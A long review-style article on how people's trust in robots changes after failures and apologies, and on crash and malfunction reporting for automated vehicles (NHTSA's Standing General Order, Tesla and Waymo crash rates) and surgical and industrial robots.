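Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested a robot's apology in person in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

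In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. It recovered to 65.6 after the apology, regaining 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and recovered to 61.8, regaining 38% of the loss.

Every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without one. People may have rated the robot very low when it failed and more moderately a few minutes later. The questionnaire also covered friendliness and communication, which a polite apology improves directly. In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth climbed back to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Participants seem to have distinguished the robot's pleasantness from its competence, but the overall trust score combines the two.

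Trust recovered after the apology even though nobody had repaired anything, and because the researchers had scripted the failures, the apology could not have made another one less likely. An apology should change how much people rely on a robot only if it contains information they can use. If a delivery robot's company told pedestrians that the robot loses track of cars behind parked vans, they could be careful near parked vans and relax elsewhere. Saying only "I'm sorry" would not help them judge where to be careful.

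Explanations might maintain trust better than apologies. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) compared people whose cooperation with a robot had failed with people whose cooperation had succeeded. Trust was significantly lower after failure, and the paper suggests that an explanation might have prevented the loss. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it, because the robot gave participants no information after the failure.

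### Which failures people mind

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured confidence in a robot by asking people to bet on it. The 326 online participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle into a bin. Before each video, they chose to bet on either the robot or a fair coin, and they lost $2 of their $10 payment if the bet failed. They also rated how sure they were of their choice from 1 to 5. The choice and the rating were combined into a score from −5, very confident in the coin, to +5, very confident in the robot.

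The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score among people who saw only a failure.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper and failed to pick it up | −3.40 |
| Moved towards the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen into a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler into the bin | −0.67 |
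| Put a reusable thermos into the bin | +0.19 |

People judged the robot more harshly when it was clumsy or froze than when it smoothly did the wrong thing. However, the evidence for a difference between the failures is weak. About 30 people watched each video, and after correction for multiple tests the result narrowly missed the preset significance threshold.

If the pattern is real, people's trust in a robot is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A care robot that smoothly hands over the wrong medicine is more dangerous than one that fumbles with the right bottle, but its patients might trust it more. Of the people who watched the robot mistakenly throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded. A company that relies on customers to report errors would miss many failures of this kind.

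People regained confidence in the robot after two videos of success, even though it never apologised. In a final choice with no money at stake, 95% of participants preferred the robot to the coin with a confidence of at least 3. When the first video showed both a failure and a success, the effect on people's next bet was statistically indistinguishable from that of a success alone. But the failure had a lasting effect on people who saw it without an immediate recovery, whose average final score was 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else.

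Success is better evidence of reliability than an apology, but two successes are not much evidence. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start, then after one failure and two successes the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding next time. This justifies betting on the robot at even odds, but not being nearly certain that it will succeed.

An experiment with an industrial arm suggests that people can also react too strongly to a single failure. In Roesler (2023), *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, following the arm's pointing to move disks between pegs. They had a printed copy of the right moves and had to press a mock emergency button if the arm's instructions differed from it. After three puzzles without an error, average trust was about 85 out of 100. The arm then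 gave one wrong instruction, and trust fell to 64 and ratings of its reliability from 94 to 66.

The shortest solution with four disks takes 15 moves, so participants had seen the arm give at least 45 correct instructions before the wrong one. The fall to 66 seems large for one error in more than 45 moves, though a rating of 66 doesn't mean participants thought the arm was right 66% of the time. One error in 45 moves might be unacceptable on a production line, and participants may have been thinking of that.

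Roesler expected people to be more forgiving of an error that a human might make. Half of the participants saw the arm choose a wrong but legal position, and the other half saw it suggest putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. Overall trust fell by a similar amount in both groups. The groups differed only in their score for the robot's purpose (its apparent motives and goodwill), which was 3.38 out of 4 after the legal error and 3.05 after the illegal one. The experiment can't show that understandable errors do less harm to trust, because participants found neither error easier to understand than the other and time constraints kept the sample smaller than planned.

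It also described the arm to some participants as a colleague called Paul and to others as a tool called PR-5. Those who worked with "Paul" rated the robot as more transparent (3.02 out of 4, against 2.59), although its actual transparency was the same. A maker could thus improve a robot's transparency ratings by describing it as a colleague with a human name.

### Trust that the robot has not earned

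A friendly manner can have a similar effect. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) report a pilot study in which people searched for a missing robot with help from Misty, a small wheeled robot. Misty offered some participants encouragement and help when they seemed frustrated, and gave others brief answers when asked. People trusted the encouraging version more, as long as they and the robot could understand each other's speech, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how accurately they completed the tasks. The study was small, and dropouts disturbed its random assignment. Even so, it is a good example of trust rising for reasons unrelated to results.

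People may also trust a robot more because they see less of what it is doing. According to the project report on Grantome, operators with less awareness of the robot's situation trusted it more. Similarly, people in the puzzle study accepted 78% of wrong placements when they could not see the AI's board and 30% when they could. A remote operator watching twenty delivery robots sees only a little of each, so she may trust them too much.

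Seeing a robot fail doesn't reliably stop people from trusting it too much. In an experiment on robots that guide people, Robinette found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. But Robinette and colleagues (2016) later found that people followed a robot in an evacuation after it had made errors. Naderi and colleagues, who report that this study had 26 participants, cite it as an example of people following an unreliable robot under pressure.

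These results are compatible, because someone can lose trust in a robot and still follow it when an alarm is sounding and there is no time to think. A fall in trust after an honest error report therefore does not prove that people will be careful later. To find out, researchers have to put people in a situation where the robot is wrong again and see what they do. This is hard to do safely when the danger seems real, and none of the apology experiments above tried it.

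### Professionals, bystanders and companies

Most of these participants had little to lose. The bets were for $2, the warehouse robot's mistakes could cost someone a $5 bonus, and the emergency button beside the industrial arm was a dummy. The sessions were also short, from about 15 minutes in the virtual warehouse to two hours with the four-legged robot, so they can't show how an operator will behave after months of 200 false alarms a day.

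Careful screening can make this problem worse. Esterwood and Robert ended the session of anyone who answered an attention check incorrectly, then recruited replacements until they had 400 participants. They excluded 296 people, more than 40% of everyone who had taken part. Such screening sensibly removes people who click at random, but it also removes those who stop paying attention, and complacent operators are among the people who most need an error report.

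The participants were mostly students and people recruited online. Engineers and regulators may respond differently, because they can ask for the logs and don't have to judge a robot from one encounter. They may also have professional reasons to be lenient or severe. None of the experiments described here measured decisions about recalling a robot or releasing a prototype. An experiment could give safety inspectors the same crash record, with and without a prompt admission from the company, and ask whether they would order a recall. The results could show whether candour makes inspectors more accurate or just more sympathetic.

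The participants in Morales Garza (2018), *Failure Is an Option*, were closer to the position of bystanders. Most helped a robot when it failed, but they were more likely to help if they had not seen it fail before. This finding could matter to a delivery company whose robots get stuck at kerbs and depend on passers-by. It is weak evidence of how safely people behave around a robot, since someone who stops helping it may still step into its path.

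In the experiments on apologies and expressions of doubt, the machine that had acted delivered the message itself. When a driverless car crashes, the message usually comes from its company, which speaks for a whole fleet and may face a lawsuit. People who heard the robot's denial in the virtual warehouse could also check it against the serial number on the box, though the denial may still have worked on some of them. A pedestrian who reads a company's account of a crash has no such evidence to check it against.

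## Crash reports from automated vehicles

The Standing General Order, a federal order issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It covers vehicles with an automated driving system, such as driverless taxis, and cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA publishes most of what the companies send, and Americans who want to check a company's account of a crash usually start there. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, and its renewal in 2026 set off a dispute about the purpose of crash reports.

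### Who must report what

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list, so private owners do not have to report crashes. The list has 106 names, including carmakers such as Ford and BMW, parts suppliers such as Bosch, and developers of driverless trucks and delivery vehicles.

A listed company must report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the car rejected it. Without the 30-second margin, a company could leave out a crash because its software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

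The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The impact need not involve the reporting company's vehicle if someone alleges that the vehicle contributed to it. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier sections were a road vehicle on NHTSA's list. When it rolled out and a driver braked hard, the company would have had nothing to report because there was no impact. If a van had then hit the back of her car and she had blamed the robot, the company would have had to report a crash.

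The consequences of the crash determine the deadline:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
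| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

The monthly reports therefore include a crash in which a robotaxi scrapes a bollard and does $400 of damage, but not one in which another driver does the same amount of damage to a parked robotaxi. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another driver hit a stationary automated vehicle.

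The 2025 amendment relaxed several earlier rules. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and had to report tow-aways involving Level 2 cars. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its follow-up often began several days after a one-day report arrived, and that most companies call it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. It estimates that the order now requires 19,208 hours of work a year from the industry, down from 31,319.

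Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they have no crashes to report. This saves some paperwork, but a company that had no crashes now looks the same as one that forgot to file.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. One report that is a month late could cost about $836,000. A single late report would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

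### What a company may withhold

Companies may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. NHTSA publishes the rest of the report, including the type of road and what the vehicle hit, but withholds personal details.

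To withhold part of a narrative from the public, the company brackets the text and sends NHTSA a request explaining why. The order directs companies to keep these requests narrow. But once a request is properly filed, the text stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on it, so a company with a weak claim can still keep an account from the public for some time.

These are also the three fields an outside engineer would most want. Without the software version, outsiders cannot tell whether an update fixed a fault or introduced one. A crash outside the operational design domain may mean that the robot failed to recognise its limits, while a crash inside it suggests that the robot could not do what it was designed to do. If a company withholds the whole narrative, as Tesla did for its early robotaxi crashes, readers may learn that a car struck a cyclist at a junction but not which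 of them was turning.

### The 2026 dispute

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public. NHTSA received a three-year approval in March 2023. When the agency asked for comments on renewing the approval, it received 14, four of them from one man. Most supported renewal but wanted changes.

Consumer Reports objected to the redactions. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the consumer organisation accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by insurers, made a narrower request. It asked NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting entire narratives and to give clear guidance on other redactions. It saw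 no reason to redact road names, since other federal crash databases include them.

NHTSA responds in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information. It adds that it has already limited what companies may claim as confidential and promises to keep reviewing the redactions. This explains why NHTSA must protect a valid claim, but not why it should let a company redact an entire crash narrative while the claim is pending.

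Consumer Reports' other objection is that the order does not require companies to look for crashes. The five-day clock starts when a company has "notice" of an alleged crash, which means it has received information about the crash from any source, including the news, whether or not it has verified the facts. Consumer Reports points out that some manufacturers collect driving data to improve their products but do not use it to detect crashes, and that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later. It wants manufacturers to be required to identify and report incidents wherever they have the technical means to do so.

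NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, not only from data that the car transmits. This does not answer the objection that a manufacturer can reduce the number of crashes it must report by not looking for them. The agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, but these are more likely to reveal a robotaxi crash in a city centre than to show that driver assistance was on when a private car ran off a country road.

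The carmakers' association, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), wanted less reporting. It objected to continuing the order in its current form and said that NHTSA had underestimated the work involved. The agency allows two hours for each report, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The association replied that companies must also check every crash they hear about, including those that turn out not to be reportable. Under a separate federal rule, manufacturers submitted about 18,000 claims and notices of crashes a year between 2018 and 2022. If each took half an hour to check, the checking would take 9,000 hours a year, nearly half of NHTSA's total estimate. Not all of those crashes involved cars with driver assistance. NHTSA kept its estimate, but the association is right that it should include the time spent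 checking.

The association also asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, because roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025 offered such systems and the reporting work would keep growing. But as more people drive with these systems, a defect in one can also hurt more people. NHTSA refused, saying that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. It also declined to extend the reporting deadline from five calendar days to five business days.

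The association proposed replacing the 30-second rule with a five-second one, citing a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA kept the longer period partly because a driver who takes control ten seconds before a crash may still be working out what the car was doing. The opposite problem is that the files include cars that a human was driving at the moment of impact. IIHS had a better remedy for this. It asked for an extra field showing what was in control immediately before the crash, so that researchers could separate these cases and still keep them in the data.

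NHTSA also rejected proposals to require reports of near misses, because of the burden, and to require independent verification, because it would slow reporting. It sees the order as an early warning that helps it decide where to investigate while the evidence is fresh. The need for speed is a reasonable argument against verifying reports before companies file them, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample afterwards.

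The agency changed nothing. In March, NHTSA (2026) had asked to extend a "currently approved" collection, but in May it asked for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one for three more years. The new wording suggests that the approval had lapsed between the two requests. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to respond to a federal collection of information that lacks a valid approval number, so a gap might give companies a defence for failing to report. The order itself runs until April 2028, and companies were still filing reports in the summer of 2026. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen most of these arguments.

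### What the counts leave out

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 3,704 on crashes of Level 2 cars. Readers cannot tell from these totals which technology or company is safer, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. A company with ten times as many crashes as its rival may have driven twenty times as far, which would make its crash rate per mile half as high.

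IIHS asked for monthly mileage by location. NHTSA refused, saying that the order is not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. That may be enough for a regulator looking for defects, since three robotaxis that fail to see the same kind of trailer are worth investigating however far the fleet has driven. But a city council or a passenger has no power to request the mileage, and the carmakers' association itself argued that the data are of limited use without it.

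Companies also differ in the share of their own crashes they learn about. On *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the files, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. If two makers' cars each had 100 reportable crashes, and the first maker learned of 95 while the second learned of 30, the first maker's cars would look about three times as dangerous.

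Tesla's Level 2 crash record is hard to interpret. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a Reuters report that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by late 2024. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with such systems on the road than other companies and collected more crash data. Both factors would raise Tesla's count even if its system were no worse than others, but they don't show that it is as good.

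The reports do not establish fault either. A company must file even if it disputes the allegation, and a robotaxi hit by another car at a red light appears in the same dataset as one that ran the light. Early reports can also be incomplete, since a car may transmit that its airbag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt. Companies must update a five-day report if they learn something materially new about certain fields, but they have no duty to seek out that information. NHTSA expects updates to only 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems and 9% of those on Level 2 cars.

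Cleaning the files is slow, and IIHS had to remove most of the records before it could compare vehicles at SAE Level 4, which can drive without a human ready to take over, with human drivers. It first excluded a quarter of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes, which it judged to be milder than those that people typically report to the police. This left about 165 of every 1,000 records. Most of these records predate the $1,000 threshold, and IIHS was not sure that the threshold makes the newer ones match police data.

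### Fourteen Tesla crashes

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. By early 2026 it had reported 14 crashes. Journalists estimated, from mileage the company had disclosed to investors, that the fleet had travelled about 800,000 miles. That is about one crash per 57,000 miles.

With so few crashes, chance has a large effect on the estimated rate. The exact Poisson interval for a count of 14 runs from 7.7 to 23.5, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. This range doesn't include any error in the mileage. If the fleet had travelled 20% fewer miles, the central estimate would be one crash per 46,000 miles, and if it had travelled 20% more, one per 69,000.

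News reports compared the result with Tesla's own estimate that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crash about four times as often. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because at the human rate 800,000 miles would produce about 3.5 collisions, and the probability of 14 or more would be less than 1 in 50,000.

The two figures include different kinds of crashes, however. Tesla must report any contact in which its robotaxi damages something, even if the repair costs $50, and must also report being hit if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Human drivers often settle such bumps privately or drive away. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police. The robotaxis also drove only in a city, where there are more things to hit than on the motorways that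 make up much of the average American's mileage.

IIHS's work gives a rough idea of how much the definition could matter. If 78% of Tesla's crashes were also too mild for a typical police report, three of the 14 would remain. That would be one crash per 267,000 miles, with an interval from 91,000 to 1.3 million, and there would no longer be evidence that the robotaxis are worse than human drivers. This is only an illustration, because IIHS derived its percentage from other vehicles, mostly under the older rules. Tesla's crashes may have been more or less serious, and the missing narratives made that hard for outsiders to judge.

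A different mistake, counting a collision between two vehicles as only one crash, can make human drivers look safer than they are. If two people each drive 250,000 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 500,000 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 250,000. The robotaxi figure is based on the number of crashes each vehicle is in, so the human figure has to be as well.

Some of the differences favour Tesla. For most of this period, an employee sat in each car and could stop it, so the software alone might have had more than 14 crashes.

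According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla has since filed four more crash reports, which came to light in July. This brings the total to at least 18 crashes if each report concerns a separate one. Updating the crash rate also requires the fleet's mileage. Eighteen crashes would mean one per 56,000 miles if the fleet had travelled 1 million miles by then, but one per 111,000 if it had travelled 2 million.

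One of the new reports describes a collision while a remote operator was controlling the vehicle. Counting it against the software would be unfair, but leaving it out would be misleading, because passengers are exposed to the risks of the whole service, including its remote staff. The developer also needs to know whether to fix the code or the operator's screen. IIHS has asked NHTSA to distinguish people who steer the vehicle remotely from people who only advise its software, which would help both in counting such collisions fairly and in deciding what to fix.

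### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxis in the United States, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates with much less guesswork. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from its own staff. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers every mile Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. Kusano and colleagues took the crashes from the Standing General Order files and built human benchmarks from crashes involving the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

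The comparison also excluded trivial bumps by counting only crashes with a reported injury, a deployed airbag or a suspected serious injury. Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the benchmark on all three measures. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (95% interval 76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

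Waymo, which updates its results online as its mileage grows, reported about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse over 127 million miles up to September 2025 than human drivers would have had. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion about them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate matches that of human drivers.

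Since Waymo chose the benchmarks and supplied the mileage, independent checks matter. Anyone can recount the crashes in NHTSA's files, and the IIHS study uses the same source. These checks test Waymo's analysis, but not whether it reported every crash. Insurance claims are a better check on that, because an injured person can file a claim whether or not Waymo has reported the crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those expected of human drivers, though Waymo staff were again among the study's authors. Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, while average human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 72%. The estimated reduction was still about 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent models, so newer cars do not explain it.

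Waymo's results are much stronger evidence than Tesla's 14 crashes because they cover about 70 times the distance and compare similar outcomes. They apply to the cities and conditions in which Waymo was driving at the time, and they become less relevant with each expansion. Most of that driving was on ordinary streets. *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman, July 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

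Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the error doesn't appear in an injury rate, although parents would want to know about it. When a driverless car gets in the way of an ambulance, someone may die because of the delay, but the company would have no crash to report. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a letter in which NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services.

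### California, Britain and the United Nations

California tried to measure errors before they caused crashes. For about a decade, companies testing automated vehicles there had to report each year how far they had driven and how often the software handed over control or the test driver took it. The press used these disengagement reports to rank companies, but they were badly suited to that purpose. A company could improve its rank by testing on quiet roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which a regulator should not encourage. California's replacement rules instead require reports of more specific events, such as system failures, vehicles that get stuck in traffic and hard braking. These are harder to manipulate, and some resemble the safety performance indicators that Koopman recommends.

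California can also record errors without relying on the company to notice them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a California officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The number of notices will depend partly on where police are looking, so it won't give a reliable error rate. The notices are still useful because they come from a witness outside the company and can record errors that don't cause a crash.

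Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, relies more on legal responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives, and the government must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a more demanding comparison than Waymo's, which uses an average that includes Americans who drive drunk or while looking at their phones. The Act makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. It also creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. A company has more reason to be candid with such an inspector than with a prosecutor, though it may still worry that the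 published findings will hurt it in court.

United Nations rules affect many countries at once, because governments that adopt them use them to approve vehicles for sale. The driver assistance regulation that the carmakers' association cited, number 171, requires a manufacturer to notify the approving authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of. It has the same weakness as NHTSA's notice rule, because a manufacturer that does not look for such occurrences will have fewer to report. A UN working party has also drafted global rules for automated driving systems, which combine a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use. A regulator following them would know what the company had claimed before release and could compare each later crash with those claims. NHTSA has asked for public comments on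 the draft to help form the American position.

### A federal test of driving

American law still has no equivalent of the approval stage. NHTSA investigates and orders recalls after problems appear, but no federal standard specifies how well a company's software must drive. The agency's regulatory agenda now includes a planned rule on performance assessment (RIN 2127-AM99). Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Stillman that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and to finish before the end of President Trump's term. A manufacturer should then "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

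A test could catch some of the failures that crash counts miss. For instance, a car could be required to show that it stops for school buses before it carries passengers, rather than being recalled after it has driven past several. But a vehicle that meets the requirements may still be unsafe. By the zero-failure bound, a car that passes a test 100 times in a row may still fail up to 3% of the time, and developers can tune their software to a published test. NHTSA would still need crash reports to find out whether vehicles that pass the test do well on real roads, and those reports would need to include mileage.

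The tests will also take time to write. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the first performance standards. In the meantime, NHTSA has allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to operate commercially with vehicles that do not meet some existing standards, such as those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and NHTSA can expand the company's permission to operate as the technology matures. This resembles the staged release that Bishop and colleagues recommend, if NHTSA bases each expansion on the record of the vehicles already in service.

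A national system may replace state rules. NHTSA says it wants to replace "an onerous patchwork" of state laws, and in July 2026 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override them. Companies would no longer have to report the same crash in several formats. But California's reports cover stuck vehicles and hard braking, which the federal order leaves out. Duffy also asked for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives". Unless these include mileage and errors that don't lead to a crash, a national system would give the public less information than Californians have now.

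## Injury and malfunction reports from other robots

Surgeons were using robots long before driverless taxis carried paying passengers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of problems with them from the start. The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, copies the movements of a surgeon's hands, so it is not autonomous. Its record is still useful here because the FDA collects reports of malfunctions as well as injuries.

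### What a MAUDE report contains

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device may have contributed to it. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that the manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence could cause death or injury. This rule is broader than the Standing General Order, which requires a report only when there is an impact. If a da Vinci freezes during an operation and the surgeon finishes safely by hand, the manufacturer may still have to file a report.

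Hospitals have narrower reporting duties. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, they must report deaths to the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They are not required to report malfunctions, so a manufacturer may never learn of one that harms nobody. Doctors and patients can file reports voluntarily.

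Each report names the device and gives the date, the type of event and codes for the problem. It has room for a description of what happened and for the manufacturer's comments. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details and marks each gap with a code that shows which it removed. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused harm. This probably makes companies more willing to file, but readers often cannot tell what the cause was. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* examined 5.1 million reports on all kinds of devices from 2015 to 2019 and found that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of cases.

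Manufacturers also frequently miss the deadline for filing reports, normally 30 days, according to a review of some 4.4 million reports described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

### Fourteen years of robotic surgery

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used language-processing software to find every MAUDE report on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Of the 10,624 reports, 144 were of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. The other 1,028 had no event type or were labeled "other". In 160 reports, an injury was mislabeled as a malfunction or something else.

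Robots did not necessarily cause all 144 deaths. The researchers read the 86 death reports filed before 2013 and found that the people who filed them blamed the inherent risks of surgery for half of the deaths, the patient's health for 12% and mistakes by staff for 7%. The rest of the reports gave no cause. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports, so these explanations mostly come from companies with a reason to blame something other than the robot. Injuries were linked to the machine more often than deaths were. Of the 410 injury reports that the researchers read, 62% involved a device malfunction.

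The table shows the main kinds of malfunction. Some reports describe more than one.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries and deaths | Switched to surgery without the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error detected by the robot | 536 | 24 (4%) | 330 (62%) |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 (7%) | 145 (53%) |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 120 (8%) | 38 (2%) |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 (17%) | 18 (2%) |
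| Instruments moving unintentionally or not working | 1,078 | 54 (5%) | 93 (9%) |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 56 (1%) | 62 (1%) |

When the robot detected an error and stopped, the surgical team usually had to give up on using it, but the patient was seldom hurt. Electrical arcing rarely interrupted an operation, but it injured patients in 17% of the reported cases. This fits the idea that undetected errors are more dangerous than detected ones, though it does not prove it. Staff cannot miss a robot that stops, but they may notice a spark only when it burns someone. Harmless sparks may therefore go unreported, so the 17% could be too high.

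A stopped robot can also lead to harm if the team does not know what to do next. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgeon decided to hold the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the failed part, poor training and possibly the surgeon's decision.

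### The missing operations

MAUDE doesn't record how many operations were performed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it alone. Alemzadeh and colleagues took the number of operations, about 1.75 million, from Intuitive Surgical's annual reports and investor presentations. They found that reports of injury or death had stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations since 2007.

Reports of all kinds rose much faster, with about 32 times as many in 2013 as in 2006, although surgeons performed only ten times as many robotic operations. Reports per operation roughly tripled, but the robot's reliability may not have fallen by as much. The manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery early in 2013, which may have prompted more reports.

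Many malfunctions still go unreported. Hospitals that published their own figures had malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, while MAUDE had malfunction reports for only 0.46% of operations. If the 3% held nationally, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions, more than six times the number reported. Part of the gap may be minor problems that hospitals counted but manufacturers did not have to report. Another reason may be that many health professionals don't report the problems they see. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimates that 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a medical device but only 17% had ever reported one, though the surveys it combined varied widely.

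Comparing types of surgery can also mislead. Reported deaths per operation were nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. But the first group of operations is more complex and more dangerous even without a robot, and surgeons had less practice at doing them with one.

The later review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still relies on Alemzadeh and colleagues for the most comprehensive data. More recent studies tend to be narrower. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during surgery made up 56% of the events.

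*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 46% describe harm to a patient. In the earlier study, 14% of reports were classed as injuries or deaths. The difference is weak evidence that the robot has become more dangerous, because the newer dataset must be only a selection of the reports filed. The FDA received 5,120 reports on surgical robots in 2013 alone.

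### Robots at work

Factory records are created when a worker is injured rather than when a robot malfunctions. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power.

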